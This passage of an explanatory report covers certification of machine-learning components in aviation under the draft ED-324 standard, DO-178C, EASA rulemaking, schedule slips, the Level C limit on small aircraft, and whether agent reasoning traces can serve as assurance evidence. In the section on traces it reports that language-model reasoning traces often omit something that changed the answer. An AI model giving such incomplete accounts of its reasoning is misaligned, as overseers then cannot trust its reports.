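The draft keeps most of the existing chain. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers treat it as a single entity for assurance. On the press, the constituent would be the camera network plus the code that scales and crops each image. Engineers would trace SYS-4 to requirements on the constituent, such as ML-1, in the usual way. They would follow the new standard's process for data, training and verification within the constituent. DO-178C would apply unchanged to the software that runs the trained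 model.

Engineers must confirm that the implemented model performs like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers cannot do this for an individual software or hardware item and must wait until the model is in place in the wider software or system.

The first issue covers supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to Level C, for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic management. It excludes human factors and information security. NPA 2025-07 also covers unsupervised learning, so the developer of an unsupervised model could fall under EASA's rules but have no industry standard to follow.

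According to the committee's presentation, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This claim deserves some scepticism, because the same presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of error. By that definition, a camera network that misses one hand in 20,000 is correct, since ML-1 allows one in 10,000. An engineer would not normally call check_curtain correct if it ignored the light curtain once in 20,000 times. The claim is harmless as long as everyone remembers that the safety argument depends entirely on the threshold.

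The schedule has slipped repeatedly:

| Date | Event or target |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | The first SAE ballot closes, with about 1,800 comments |
| 1 August to mid-September 2025 | EUROCAE holds an open consultation |
| August 2025 | The committee plans a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026 |
| Annual report for 2025 | The target is the third quarter of 2026 |
| Late October 2026 | The target is 31 December 2026 |

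EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from anyone who registered, including non-members. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes extensive comments from across the industry and, since then, strong agreement on the technical content. However, the committee's page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026. It also gave 30 June 2027 as the target for the worked use cases, a year later than planned. If those dates hold, applicants will have the standard for six months before they can see the committee's examples of how to apply it.

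Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would arrive in time for the agency's rulemaking. EASA's conditions for recognising the standard included that it serve both aircraft and air traffic management and reflect practice from several real uses. EASA still referred to the draft in NPA 2025-07, so its proposed rules now refer to a text that the committee can change.

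### What does the Level C limit mean on a small aircraft?

On a large passenger aircraft, a limit at Level C mostly keeps learned parts away from anything that could kill people, because software whose failure would be catastrophic is Level A. But EUROCAE points out that, on many small general-aviation aircraft, software with the same catastrophic failure may need only Level C, so the limit may not keep learned parts out of it. Regulators accept less rigour for that category of aircraft.

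The draft of ED-324 sets its limit by assurance level, up to Level C, so a developer could apparently use the draft for a learned function on a light aircraft even if a failure could kill everyone on board. The limit is therefore a weaker guide to the worst possible accident than it seems. The policy may still be reasonable, and it fits the FAA's wish to gain experience where the overall risk is lower.

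Another EUROCAE group is working on software for lower-risk aviation and planned to release a draft standard for consultation in 2026. It argues that Level C is sometimes too demanding and Level D too light, with no level in between. The group also wants to address AI. The gap between Levels C and D is particularly wide for a neural network because of the traceability links that DO-178C adds at Level C.

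Companies are already building functions for this range. Durand told the panel in Evans that Joby uses machine learning only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Its aircraft has stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway. Dmitriev and colleagues assign Level C to a comparable function, which brakes a taxiing aircraft if the pilot ignores a sign. Durand also takes the monitor approach, surrounding each model with hardware and software that detect a fault, alert the pilot and fall back to a safe mode.

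### Where would an agent's traces and logs fit?

The evidence for the cruising-altitude network included no reasoning trace, because the network writes no text, and no service record, because it had not been in service. The agreement is therefore no precedent for accepting either one in place of a link to a requirement.

EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to maintain "traceable records" to support oversight, investigations and continuous safety improvement. Those are the purposes of an event log rather than a trace matrix.

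A reasoning trace comes closer to what EASA calls explainability. The definition, as quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, requires that people receive understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results. A language model's trace is usually understandable and often relevant, but it is less reliable, since experiments keep finding traces that omit something that changed the answer. EASA expects additional safety measures where developers cannot get full insight into a model, so a developer would have a better chance of success offering a trace as a supplement to a monitor than as a substitute for one.

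The cockpit system in EASA's competition may test this. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, told AVweb that the pilot remains the decision-maker and that the crew should be able to trace the software's reasoning. This kind of traceability is for the user, who can reject a suggestion that makes no sense, and it does not require a link from the reasoning to the software's requirements.

Standards for more capable agents are further away. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue of ED-324. EUROCAE aims to have a report on the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning ready by 30 June 2027. The relevant standard for agents that write software is DO-330, on tool qualification, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-215. The committee responsible agreed in 2025 to reopen it and expects the revised version in 2029.
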